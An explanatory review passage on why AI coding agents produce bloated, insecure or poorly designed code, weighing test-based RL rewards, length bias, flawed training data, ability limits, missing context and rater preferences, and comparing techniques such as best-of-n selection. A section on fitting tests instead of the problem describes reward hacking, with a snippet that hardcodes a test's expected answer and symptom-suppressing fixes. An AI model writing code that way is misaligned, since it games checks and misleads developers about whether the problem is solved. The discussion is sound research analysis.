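In SlopCodeBench, agents mostly coped with their own messy code for three to eight checkpoints, so a reward for passing tests over sequences that short would probably do little to discourage it. Messier code tended to cost slightly more to extend, so a reward that also penalized computing time might help a little. Poor structure may only lower the reward substantially over much longer sequences, which are expensive to train on.

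### Whether length bias makes code longer

Some of the extra length could in principle come from the training algorithm, whatever the reward measures. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. In the group where five of eight solutions pass, a passing solution gets +0.0077 per token if it is 100 tokens long and +0.0019 if it is 400, so training pushes harder towards short passing solutions than long ones. Failing solutions of the same lengths get −0.0129 and −0.0032 per token, so the penalty per token is weaker for long failures.

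Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on mathematics problems. With standard GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after the reward began improving more slowly. When they removed the divisions by length and standard deviation, answers grew less and incorrect ones became substantially shorter. They also found division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older RL method, so the bias is not specific to GRPO.

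Other papers mostly agree about the direction. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes much of the growth in length to training on incorrect answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that incorrect answers tend to be longer than correct ones when a small model trains with GRPO. In a comparison on 100 school mathematics problems in *R²PO* (2026), correct answers still averaged 212 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while incorrect answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295.

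The size of the effect is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias matters little there. It finds that a stronger bias in GSPO, a related method, makes answers shorter.

Length bias is therefore a weak explanation for bloated code that passes its tests, because among passing answers it favors short ones. It better fits one programmer's observation that o3 left out comments and even deleted existing ones, which made the programmer wonder whether shorter code earned more reward. The lengths in these experiments also include the model's reasoning, and the clearest measurements come from mathematics, so the findings may not carry over to the length of a finished program.

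### How code can fit the tests instead of the problem

A model can also earn the reward without solving the general problem. The crudest way is to recognise a test and return its expected answer:

```python
if country == "UK" and weight == 5:
    return 8.5
```

Developers hide the tests to make it harder for a model to write code that works only on the tested inputs, but the model may still guess those inputs from examples in the task. If such code earns full reward during training, the model becomes more likely to write code like it again.

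A narrow fix is a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose a program crashes because a list is sometimes empty when it should not be. A model can make the failing test pass by catching the error and returning a default value. But the bug that empties the list remains, and the next developer has to understand the workaround as well as find the bug.

The data company Scale AI looked at AI-written fixes that passed their tests but scored below its acceptance threshold on a rubric. In 54% of these cases, the low score reflected substantive problems. Some fixes suppressed a symptom without repairing the bug, and others missed unusual inputs that no test covered. A test-based reward would have given all of these fixes full credit.

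That figure calls for caution, because Scale AI was evaluating its own rubrics, and in the other 46% the objections were not substantive. Many of the flaws were functional, so more thorough tests would have caught some of them. The comparison shows code that a test-based reward would encourage, but it can't show that the models learned to write it from such a reward.

### Whether developers reward only tests

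All of these routes depend on tests supplying most of the reward, which is largely the case in published research. In his review of 2025, which the developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy describes RL with automatically verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training that year. Robeyns and Aitchison list several papers that train models on test results and say they knew of none that had added a reward for code quality.

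In the broadest check, Masud and colleagues found that rewards from running code remained dominant in the papers they surveyed, which go up to the end of 2025. Their detailed comparison includes seven systems that write programs from a description. All seven use such a reward, and five use no other type. PPO-Coder adds a score for structural similarity to a reference solution, and Posterior-GRPO adds a score for the model's reasoning when the program works. Neither addition directly measures whether the finished program is maintainable, secure or efficient.

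Rewards for repairing reported bugs are somewhat more varied. Most of the systems use repository tests, but SWE-RL compares the model's change with the one the project's developers made. This may teach some quality indirectly, since the developers wrote their change for a real codebase, but it also gives a low score to a good solution that looks different. A few systems reward a particular aspect of quality. SecCoderX, for example, uses a learned judge to encourage secure code.

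The survey probably understates how common plain test-based rewards are. Masud and colleagues left out papers that use a generic success signal without analysing the reward's design, and these papers are the most likely to reward tests alone. However, they found that preference rewards, which can reflect readability, were growing fastest. They also propose a reporting standard, because many papers report final results with too little evidence of how well the reward itself worked.

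There is much less evidence about the most widely used models. Leading laboratories disclose little about which tests they use in their rewards, whether they also score quality, and how much weight each part gets. Karpathy told Patel that the laboratories are "fairly closed" and that he did not know what they were doing. Tests are unlikely to be the only influence on these models, since developers commonly also train on human preferences, but outsiders can't tell how much those preferences concern code.

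Some smaller companies say they already reward more than correctness. Cosine, which sells a coding agent, says its training process first verifies each change, then grades the change's quality, and combines both results in the final reward.

Larger laboratories may have made similar changes. One programmer in the discussion of GPT-4's successors expected them to do so once good code became a bigger competitive advantage than high benchmark scores. The programmer thought this would require no new technique, because models can already review code well enough to catch many of these faults. Until laboratories publish their rewards, the claim that those rewards depend mainly on tests rests on published research and on the style of the models' code. Models could also have learned that style from the code in their pretraining data.

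## What else could explain it?

The other common explanations are that models imitate flawed public code, that they aren't capable of good design, that they lack information about the project, and that people prefer this style of code. Some writers hold several of these views.

### Flawed training code

Models learn from public code, much of which is mediocre. Agile Pain Relief's *GenAI Code Quality*, a blog post from a company that trains software teams, notes that programmers used to joke about never copying code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and argues that models now copy it at scale.

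Leading laboratories don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't trace a flaw in a commercial model's code back to the examples the model learned from. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models themselves. They took 4.4 million Python functions with short descriptions from The Stack, a public collection of source code. The static analyzer Semgrep found quality issues in 4.98% of the functions. The team then fine-tuned a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder, on all 4.4 million and had it write about 551,000 new functions from descriptions. Of these, 5.85% had quality issues, a slightly higher share than in the training data.

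Next, they removed every training function that Semgrep had flagged or that contained a syntax error, about 6% of the total. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest and gave it the same descriptions.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with quality issues | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
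| HumanEval pass@1 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Cleaning the training data cut the share of flawed functions by 63%, with no significant change in correctness. For example, both fine-tuned models wrote a working function that turns a vehicle listing's identifier into a fixed-length code. The model trained on the uncleaned data used MD5, an old algorithm that Semgrep flags as insecure, while the model trained on the cleaned data used the safer SHA-256.

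The experiment also suggests that habits from pretraining aren't permanent. The original model had already learned from two trillion tokens, and one more round of training on clean examples cut its rate of flawed functions from 7.09% to 2.16%. Later training with a different reward might do the same.

But Semgrep both cleaned the data and graded the output, so the improvement covers only faults that Semgrep recognises. Of its 686 rules, 582 concern security and only 16 maintainability. The functions were also short, so the experiment can't show how a model would organise a large program. And because it involved no RL, it can't show whether flaws learned from data survive training on rewards.

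Copying the training data doesn't explain all of the faults either. Maintainability issues made up about 20% of the issues in the full training set but 65% of those in code from the model trained on it. Two faults account for most of the difference: leaving out the parentheses needed to call a function, and writing an `if` statement whose two branches do the same thing. Improta and colleagues note that both are rare in human code, but the model produced them far more often. The training data still had an influence, since cleaning it reduced maintainability issues by about 71%.

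There is even less evidence about program structure. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on training data and AI-written code. Fourteen link incorrect or outdated training code to incorrect output, and ten link vulnerable training code to insecure output. Only one links poorly structured training code to poorly structured output. That paper measured only the output and proposed the training data as a likely cause.

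Defensive code may also come from training data. One study in the review found that AI-written code was at least as robust as human code in 94.2% of the cases annotators compared, and the researchers suggested that the models had learned styles of input checking from their training data.

Orlanski and colleagues found that agents' code was about twice as verbose and eroded as code in public repositories. Imitation doesn't easily explain this gap, because a model that reproduced the average public repository would score about the same as it. Imitation could still explain the gap if most training code is worse than the code in those repositories, for example because it comes from tutorials and one-off scripts.

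### Limits of ability

Good design depends partly on predicting the future. `shipping_table` is better than `shipping_branches` because the carrier will probably change its prices or add countries. In a large system, a programmer makes many such predictions, and they affect one another.

The research paper *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) argues that an engineer has to know how a system might change and how well different designs would handle those changes. The researchers believed that the language models of early 2025 could not plan at this level. In one of their examples, a programmer building a restaurant's database can store customer reviews in a separate table or add a rating and a review to each customer's record. The second option is simpler and works until a customer wants to review a second visit. Tests for the first version of the software would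 probably pass with either design.

A programmer also needs to know what the rest of the codebase does. Some codebases have millions of lines, more than a model can read at once, so an agent has to choose which files to look at. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* cites Ding and colleagues (2023), who found that even models given the relevant code often misused it.

Some developers report similar problems with much newer models. In *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a developer who uses GPT 5.5 and 5.6 reports that the agent commonly writes two to three times as much code as necessary. In one session, the agent wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour, and the developer spent four hours prompting it to shorten and simplify them. To the developer, the agent seems much less capable of simplifying code than of writing it.

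A model may also be able to recognise a problem but not fix it. *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* (2025) cites an experiment by Nunes and colleagues in which models identified maintainability issues, but most of their fixes stopped the code from compiling or broke something else.

Many people who think the limit on AI code quality is fundamental draw on the computer scientist Peter Naur's 1985 essay "Programming as Theory Building". Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program works, which he called a theory, and that the code is a by-product.

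*Why LLMs Can't Build Software*, a post by the code editor company Zed, applies a similar idea to language models. It argues that good engineers keep two mental models, one of what the code should do and one of what it does, and compare them. Beyond a certain complexity, it says, language models can't keep both clear, so when a test fails they guess whether the code or the test is wrong.

Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, argues that agents can form theories of a codebase. In their logs, they propose and test hypotheses about the code, and he doubts that anything could debug a million lines without a theory. He thinks the bigger problem is that agents can't keep a theory between sessions, so they have to rebuild it each time, and documentation helps only a little.

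Others think the limit is permanent. *Naur vs LLMs* argues that a programmer develops a theory by doing the work, while a language model only takes in the text that the work produced. In *The fundamental misunderstanding fueling AI coding hype*, a developer with eight years of experience calls agents "ontologically incapable" of replacing him, rather than "not yet there".

These writers mostly agree that agents have trouble understanding or designing at least some software. They disagree about whether any change in reward could remove this limit. The argument in *Naur vs LLMs* fits pretraining better than it fits RL, where a model learns from programs it wrote itself. Zed calls the problems "hopefully not insurmountable" but expects that solving them will take changes in how developers build and optimise models. The developer who needed four hours to shorten a few hundred lines also got a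 good design for a hard problem from GPT 5.6's Ultra setting, after asking it to examine the problem closely.

If developers have rarely rewarded a model for good design, it could design badly because it lacks the training or because it lacks the capacity. The resulting code would look much the same either way, so the badly designed code that today's models write isn't enough to tell whether training rewards are the cause.

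### Missing information

Even an excellent programmer will write the wrong code if nobody explains what the project needs. *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to build a login page. The model has seen many login pages, but the request contains almost no information about this one, so it has to guess the details.

Even a model that usually guesses correctly will often get something wrong when a request leaves many decisions open. If there are 20 such decisions and the model independently guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, it will get all 20 right only 12% of the time. If it guesses each one correctly 95% of the time, that rises to 36%.

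*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* describes a case from SWE-bench in which a user of the astronomy library astropy asked for support for loading data from another file format. Developers who add a format normally support both reading and writing it, but the request didn't mention writing, and the models implemented only reading. Requests also rarely explain which trade-offs a project prefers. A long-lived project may accept slower code that is easier to read, while a program that must respond in milliseconds may need faster code even if it is harder to read.

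Practitioners surveyed for *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) also named unclear requirements and missing context among the main limitations of language models in design work.

Reviewers often give human contributors details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the bug reports and code changes behind many benchmarks came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so a task description may not contain everything its tests check. The models in METR's study had no such exchange.

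This explanation works best for conventions that nobody has written down. It can't account for an unused import, and it only partly accounts for a function that duplicates one already in the repository, because the agent could have found the original. An agent could also ask about anything it can't find. According to *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, models rarely do so, whereas developers routinely ask colleagues to clarify a task. Reward design may partly explain this too. In training that relies on automatic tests, usually nobody is available to answer a question, so asking one earns no reward.

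Stating a requirement doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it, either. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added five instructions to each of 1,140 programming tasks, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the number of branches in a function. The best of 31 models followed all five in 46.75% of tasks. If the instructions were equally hard and independent, it would have followed each one about 86% of the time. Zhong and colleagues left out instructions that a model almost always followed, so a typical project's conventions may be easier to follow than these.

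### Human preference

During preference training, a rater who compares two programs for a few minutes may take comments and extra checks as signs of care. Whoever maintains the program later has to read and change the extra code.

A mild preference among raters could become a strong habit in the model. In a common type of reward model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer a heavily commented version, it scores about 0.41 higher than the plain one, which is ln(0.6/0.4). Training that only maximised this score would produce the commented version every time, even though 40% of raters preferred the plain one. Developers usually also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which weakens the effect.

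There is good evidence that users care about more than correctness. In Copilot Arena, programmers choose between code suggestions from different models. Zhong and colleagues point out that the resulting rankings correlate weakly or even negatively with scores on functional benchmarks. On the coding questions in LMArena, another site where users compare models, a score that combined correctness with instruction following matched users' ratings better than either did alone. But neither result shows that users favor long or cautious code, which is different from code that follows instructions.

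In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied style preferences directly by having 73 programmers compare 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differed in commenting, complexity, modularity or readability. The programmers' ratings were fairly balanced across a six-point scale, while most of the language models rating the same pairs mainly chose the extremes. In a separate survey, 25 developers said the importance of these properties depends on the project and its requirements.

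These results suggest that experts don't share a single set of preferences that a reward could capture. They also show a risk in replacing human raters with a language model, since the model being trained could learn a style that few experts want. They don't show that experts prefer heavily commented code in general, and practitioners in *Using LLMs in Software Design* complained that long responses were hard to read, though they were talking about design work, not specifically about code.

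The preference explanation therefore has the least direct support of the four. It also fits poorly with the complaint that code became harder to read as training shifted from human ratings towards tests.

If it is true, though, rewards still explain low code quality, because a preference score is a reward. The remedy would be different, because better tests would do little and the reward might need a quality term that outweighs raters' preferences.

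### What each explanation predicts

These causes can all affect the same piece of code. A model might learn from public code to catch every exception, and keep doing so because this rarely makes a test fail. It might then do the same in a project whose developers want errors to stop the program but have never written that down.

*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* attributes low code quality to limited planning, vague requests and RL with test cases. Agile Pain Relief also lists several causes, including pass/fail rewards, training on average internet code and ignorance of the customer's business. These causes can coexist, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. The exception is a fixed limit on ability, because a better reward would not help where the limit applies.

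The explanations can still be compared by what each would predict if it were the only cause. Changing the reward won't show whether bad habits came from test-based rewards or flawed training data, because it might remove them in either case. Changing the reward is more useful for testing whether a limit is fixed. Asking for better code can also give mixed results. In SlopCodeBench, prompts improved the first version but did not stop the later decline.

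| Explanation | Asking for better code, or selecting it from several attempts | Comparing stronger with weaker models | Changing only the reward | Comparing rewarded with unrewarded qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-based reward | Quality improves a lot, because the model can already write better code | Stronger models pass more tests, but their working code is no better | Default quality improves | Correctness improves, while unrewarded qualities stay flat or get worse |
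| Flawed training code | Quality improves where the training data also contained good examples | Quality stays close to that of the training code | Quality may improve if the reward can override learned habits | Quality depends on how common each fault was in the training data, not on the reward |
| Limit of ability | Small faults disappear, but design stays poor | Design improves with ability if the limit belongs to current models, and stays flat if it is fixed | Design hardly improves | Qualities that need foresight stay poor even when rewarded |
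| Missing information | A general request helps little, but stating the project's conventions helps a lot | The gap is small unless stronger models infer more from the codebase | Project-specific quality hardly improves, unless the reward teaches the model to look or ask for information | Qualities that depend on unwritten conventions stay poor even when rewarded |
| Human preference | Quality improves when the request overrides the usual style | Both show the same style if they learned from similar ratings | Style changes if the preference reward changes, but much less if only the tests do | Features that raters notice become common, while problems they overlook remain |

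## Can models write better code than they do by default?

Researchers can test two of these predictions without training a model: whether code improves when someone asks for quality or picks the best of several attempts, and whether stronger models write better code than weaker ones. The largest experiment so far, in the second half of Kadam's review, tested ten techniques for improving code on the same models and tasks. Seven of them leave the model unchanged.

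### How Kadam compared the techniques

The main experiment uses four models. The strongest is Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, and the weakest is gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The other two are versions of Google's Gemma 4. The experiment compares techniques at the same number of model calls per task (1, 4, 8 or 16), because a method that uses four calls should have to beat other ways of using four calls. Kadam ran each configuration three times. In total, the experiments took 13.69 million requests and cost about $70,000.

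The maintainability tasks come from RACE and NoFunEval, the two benchmarks that state a quality requirement in the prompt. Kadam measured the resulting code in three ways:

- maintainability issues per thousand lines, as counted by SonarQube
- average cognitive complexity per function
- a score from 1 to 5 from an LLM judge, adjusted so that longer code doesn't score higher just for being longer

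Five of the approaches matter most for whether models can write better code. The baseline is a single attempt. The quality instruction adds a request naming the quality Kadam wants. Best-of-4 generates four solutions, discards those that fail the task's example tests, and keeps the one with the fewest warnings, weighted by importance, from three analyzers (Pylint, Bandit and Safety). The analyzer loop shows the model up to three of these warnings at a time and asks for a revision, which it keeps only if the revision still passes the example tests and has fewer warnings. In the reviewer setup, the model criticises its own code against a rubric in a separate conversation and then revises it.

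The study has obvious weaknesses. It is a preprint by a single author, whose employer, Cerby, funded it. The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, screened papers for the review, extracted their results, wrote code for the experiment, criticised that code and judged it.

To check the Opus judge's scores, Kadam had a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, score the same code. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.72. Kadam also rated 440 pieces of code by hand, and those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the Opus judge's scores. An engineer rated 383 of the same pieces without seeing any of the other scores. But the two people agreed only moderately, and every human rater works at Cerby.

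### What asking and selecting achieve

The table shows the results for the strongest and the weakest model. Lower is better for issues and complexity, and higher is better for the judge's score.

| | Opus 5.5: issues | Complexity | Judge | gpt-oss: issues | Complexity | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.37 | 7.68 | 4.30 | 29.22 | 10.72 | 3.55 |
| Quality instruction, one call | 26.56 | no clear change | up by about 0.1 | 33.21 | no clear change | no clear change |
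| Quality instruction with best-of-4 | 20.01 | 7.53 | 4.42 | 27.14 | 10.25 | 3.73 |
| Best-of-4 | 15.32 | 7.26 | 4.73 | 21.82 | 10.40 | 3.92 |
| Reviewer, four calls | 17.80 | 7.01 | 4.47 | 25.83 | 9.29 | 4.11 |
| Analyzer loop, up to four calls | 7.81 | 7.75 | 4.53 | 11.31 | 9.79 | 3.75 |

The quality instruction alone raised the issue count on all four models. The code became 9% to 14% longer and had more issues for its length. Combining the instruction with best-of-4 appears to help a little, but best-of-4 alone helps much more, so the gain comes from the selection.

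The prompt for the single attempt already contained the benchmark's own requirement, such as a rule about names, comments or function length, so the extra instruction had little left to add. The result therefore doesn't show that models can't follow a request for quality, and the baseline isn't quite default behaviour. In SlopCodeBench, where the ordinary prompt asked only for working code, adding a list of specific habits to avoid more than halved erosion for GPT 5.5. Together, the two results suggest that a prompt needs to name the faults to avoid, because a general request for good code doesn't identify them.

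Results from another set of tasks support the same conclusion. Kadam gave the models 470 prompts drawn from Stack Overflow questions and describes no built-in maintainability requirement for them. Opus 5.5's code had at least one maintainability issue in 87% of single attempts, 75% with best-of-4 alone, and 83% with both best-of-4 and the instruction.

Best-of-4 says the most about ability. It cut Opus 5.5's issues by 28% and gpt-oss's by 25%, although selection does not change a model's weights or give it any new information. All four candidates come from the same model and the same prompt, so whatever the winning one does well was already within the model's range. The model just doesn't do it every time. Suppose a model writes a clean solution in 30% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts is clean is

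1 − 0.7ⁿ

which is 76% for four attempts and more than 99% for sixteen. A user who takes the first attempt gets clean code only 30% of the time. An RL reward that ranked solutions in the same way would therefore have better code to reinforce.

SonarQube's issue count includes reports from the same analyzers used to pick the winner, so some of the drop in issues is a result of the selection method. The other two measures, complexity and the judge's score, are not used in the selection. On Opus 5.5, complexity fell by 5% and the judge's score rose by 0.43, both well outside the margin of error. On gpt-oss, the judge's score rose by 0.37, but the drop in complexity was right at the edge of the margin of error.

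The selected code did not fail more often. On the short functions of HumanEval+, best-of-4 raised Opus 5.5's pass rate from 96.4% to 98.1% and gpt-oss's from 81.3% to 84.9%. On contest problems published after the models' training, neither model's pass rate clearly changed. Kadam measured maintainability on all the code, including programs that failed their tests. A short broken program can look tidy, so a drop in the pass rate could have made the selected code seem more maintainable than it was.

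With more attempts, Opus 5.5's issue count kept falling, to 14.06 with eight and 10.03 with sixteen, which is less than half the original count. gpt-oss stayed at around 21 after the first four attempts. The weaker model may not be able to write much better code, or the ranking rule may have been too crude to pick out its better solutions. The rule ignores complexity, so it could easily discard a simpler solution because of a missing comment. These results are therefore a lower bound on how well each model can write code.

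The reviewer setup reduced complexity more than best-of-4 did, by 9% on Opus 5.5 and 13% on gpt-oss, so both models could find and fix at least some structural problems in their own code. The rubric and the separate conversation seem to matter, because when Kadam simply had Opus 5.5 criticise and revise its answer, its judge score only went from 4.30 to 4.31.

Kadam ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, ten of which retrain the model. Compared with a single attempt, 51 of the 66 improved the quality they targeted. But only one beat best-of-n, which samples several attempts and keeps the best, by more than the margin of error on its main measure. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such results. So most techniques that promise better code may mainly be finding code that the model sometimes writes anyway. That helps anyone who wants to elicit better code with few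 resources, but none of these techniques clearly took the model beyond its usual range.

### Why fewer warnings did not mean equally better code

The analyzer loop cut issues much more than any other technique, by 63% on Opus 5.5 and 61% on gpt-oss, but the other measures improved far less. On Opus 5.5, complexity did not fall, though the judge scored the code higher than a single attempt. On all four models, the judge rated the loop's code below best-of-4's, even though best-of-4 left almost twice as many issues on Opus 5.5.

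A likely reason is that the loop prompts the model to make local repairs. If Pylint warns that `shipping_branches` from the parcel example has no documentation, the model adds a line describing the function. The warning disappears, but the three copies of the price per kilogram remain. Best-of-4 compares whole solutions, so it might replace `shipping_branches` with something like `shipping_table`.

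The human ratings are less clear than the judge's. Averaged over the four models, people rated the loop's code 0.14 points lower than best-of-4's (margin of error about 0.26). So people did not clearly prefer best-of-4, but they also did not see the large improvement that the issue count suggests.

The loop also sometimes broke working code. Opus 5.5's pass rate on HumanEval+ fell from 96.4% to 90.2%, even though the loop only kept revisions that passed the example tests. HumanEval+ is old, so models have probably seen its problems, but the pass rate also fell from 75.2% to 66.2% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 repository tasks written in 2026. There was no such loss on the recent contest problems.

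gpt-oss solves far fewer problems than Opus 5.5, yet it removed almost the same share of issues once it had a list of them. Faults of this kind are therefore mostly a matter of default behaviour. A model that can fix a fault as soon as somebody points it out can also write code without it, although it may not be able to notice the fault unaided. Complexity was harder to improve, and no technique reduced it by more than about 13% on either model.

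### Whether agents plan when nobody tells them to

Good design usually takes some planning, and agents may skip planning even when they can do it. *RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) tested this with 100 programming tasks and four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. All four used the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, so any difference in their results comes from the harness or from chance.

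Each agent received scores for both how it worked and what it produced. The process score runs from 0 to 1 and combines seven measures, including whether the agent writes a plan and follows it, whether it tests its own work, and whether it recovers from errors without repeating a failed approach.

| Harness | Planning | Process score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop with basic tools | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
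| Agent-Skills | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Superpowers | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Agent-Rigor | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Agent-Rigor requires the agent to write a plan before it edits any code. With the other harnesses, the agent usually began coding soon after reading the task. Madiraju and Madiraju conclude that agents can plan but do not unless something prompts them to. Planning also seems to have saved more tokens than it used, because the average task took about 37,400 tokens with Agent-Rigor and 42,500 without it.

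Madiraju and Madiraju built Agent-Rigor themselves, and they acknowledge that its process score is high partly because the benchmark rewards the behaviour that the harness enforces. The outcome score is more independent, since it covers whether the code passes its tests, includes the requested features and leaves existing functions intact. But the improvement in outcomes is hard to attribute to planning, because Superpowers and Agent-Skills also raised the outcome score without much more planning than the plain loop. Within each harness, tasks with a better process score were hardly more likely to succeed (the correlation was 0.12 for Agent-Rigor and 0.05 for the plain loop).

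The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the finished code is easy to maintain, and Kadam's results give reason not to assume that it is. When Opus 5.5 had to plan a function's structure before writing it, in a single call, its issues rose from 21.37 to 26.88 per thousand lines. Planning may be unnecessary for one short function, whereas an agent changing several files has more to plan.

*RigorBench* therefore supports the narrow claim that a current model can practise at least one useful engineering habit that it doesn't practise by default. A test-based reward could explain this, since it gives no direct credit for a plan. Pretraining could also explain it, because public repositories rarely include the plans behind finished code.

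### Whether security hints produce secure code

Asking a model for better code seems to help much less with security. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that a developer added with a security flaw, which was later fixed. They removed the feature from the codebase and asked an agent to write it again. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether the new code has the same flaw.

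In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. A secure version takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version worked correctly but returned immediately when there was no usable password, so an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

The best combination in the study, Claude 4 Sonnet with the agent framework SWE-agent, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but the code was also secure for just 11.8% of the tasks. This means about 79% of its working solutions had a security flaw, even though the prompt included a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger prompts with the same model and framework.

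| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent first lists likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the type of weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Even when the prompt named the type of weakness, almost three-quarters of the working solutions were still insecure. This is closer to what would happen if the agent lacked the ability to write secure code. The agent also had trouble identifying risks. When it made its own list, it picked an average of 7.2 types of weakness per task and still often missed the right one, although a task typically had only one. It found the right type for 67% of the solutions that turned out to be secure and 56% of those that worked but were insecure.

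When the agent listed the weaknesses first, its code no longer worked for some tasks that it had solved securely with the general reminder. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements.

These tasks are unusually hard, because human developers made a mistake in every one the first time. The 79% is not an estimate for ordinary requests, nor is it evidence that agents are worse than people. The experiment with hints used only one model, from May 2025, with one attempt per task and no feedback from a security test.

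On shorter programs, a newer model can do somewhat better without retraining. In Kadam's experiment, choosing the best of 16 attempts raised the share of Opus 5.5's CWEval answers that were both correct and secure from 74.9% to 86.3%. The gain with four attempts was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Whether stronger models write better code

Kadam also compared thirteen models on single attempts, adding GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and seven leading open models to the original four. The measure of ability is the share of problems a model solved from programming contests held after July 1, 2026, too recent for the problems to have been in any of the models' training data. This share ranges from 22% for gpt-oss to 70% for Opus 5.5.

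A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two measures move together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. These are the correlations with the contest pass rate:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per thousand lines | −0.96 |
| Judge's score | 0.90 |
| Security issues per thousand lines | −0.97 |
| Working and secure code, CWEval | 0.95 |
| Working and secure code, BaxBench | 0.97 |
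| Efficiency by processor instructions, EvalPerf | 0.22 |
| Efficiency by running time, Mercury | 0.15 |

Stronger models wrote cleaner code. This is evidence against the simplest version of the reward explanation, in which training makes models better at passing tests and leaves the rest of their code unchanged. It is also evidence against a permanent limit on code quality, at least for the qualities measured here in short programs.

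But the correlations overstate the case. CWEval and BaxBench give credit only to code that works, so a model that solves more problems will tend to score higher even if its working code is no more secure. The maintainability figures come from prompts that state a requirement, so stronger models may score higher partly because they follow instructions better. Kadam's conclusion that stronger models write cleaner code "by default" goes a little further than these tasks support. The three weakest models also solve at most 28% of the contest problems, while the other ten solve at least 41%, and a gap that large between two groups can produce a high correlation by itself.

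Zhao and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by comparing models only on tasks that all of them had solved. On those tasks, 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.0% for Kimi K2 and 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4 Sonnet had solved the most tasks overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro the fewest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can be better at writing working code without being better at making it secure.

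The two Gemini models are especially useful to compare because they are successive versions from one developer. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved 37.1% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 18.3%, but averaged over three agent frameworks, a smaller share of the newer model's solutions was secure. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the training behind the newer model's reasoning improves correctness but does not do enough for security. That fits the reward explanation, though they could not see how Google trained either model. However, with SWE-agent alone, the newer model was more secure.

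Security is still a problem for much newer models. In Kadam's run of SusVibes, the frontier models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the gap for Claude 4 Sonnet was 45 points. The share of working solutions that are insecure can fall substantially even if this gap barely changes. A model that solves 57% of tasks with a 45-point gap has security flaws in 79% of its working solutions, while one that solves 90% with a 41-point gap has them in 46%. On FrontierCode, Kadam found that the penalty for poor quality was only 1 to 8 points, so security appears to lag further behind correctness than the qualities in that benchmark's rubric do.

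Efficiency is the clearest exception to the pattern. On EvalPerf, gpt-oss scored 79.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 78.1, although Opus 5.5 solved three times as many contest problems. Yet stronger models are much better at making code fast when that is the task. In GSO and SWE-fficiency, an agent must speed up existing code in a repository. Scores on these benchmarks correlated with the pass rate on DeepSWE at 0.95 and 0.98, respectively.

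Models' ability to write fast code seems to grow with their general ability, but the speed of the code they write by default hardly changes. One would expect this if training rewarded correct answers but not speed beyond the tests' time limits. Another possible explanation is that many short functions have one obvious solution, which every model finds, leaving little room for a stronger model to write faster code. When Kadam tested 22 techniques aimed at efficiency on Gemma 4 31B, only nine lowered the number of instructions, which suggests that better solutions were either rare or hard to elicit.

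### Why thirteen models can't settle the cause

One of the two main readings of the link between ability and maintainability is that code quality improves with ability. A model that understands a problem well has less need for redundant checks and special cases, and it is more likely to know a library function that replaces twenty lines of its own. On this view, code would get cleaner as models improve even if developers never rewarded cleanliness. The correlation of −0.97 between the pass rate on DeepSWE and erosion in SlopCodeBench fits this reading, since it suggests that stronger agents also keep longer programs better organized.

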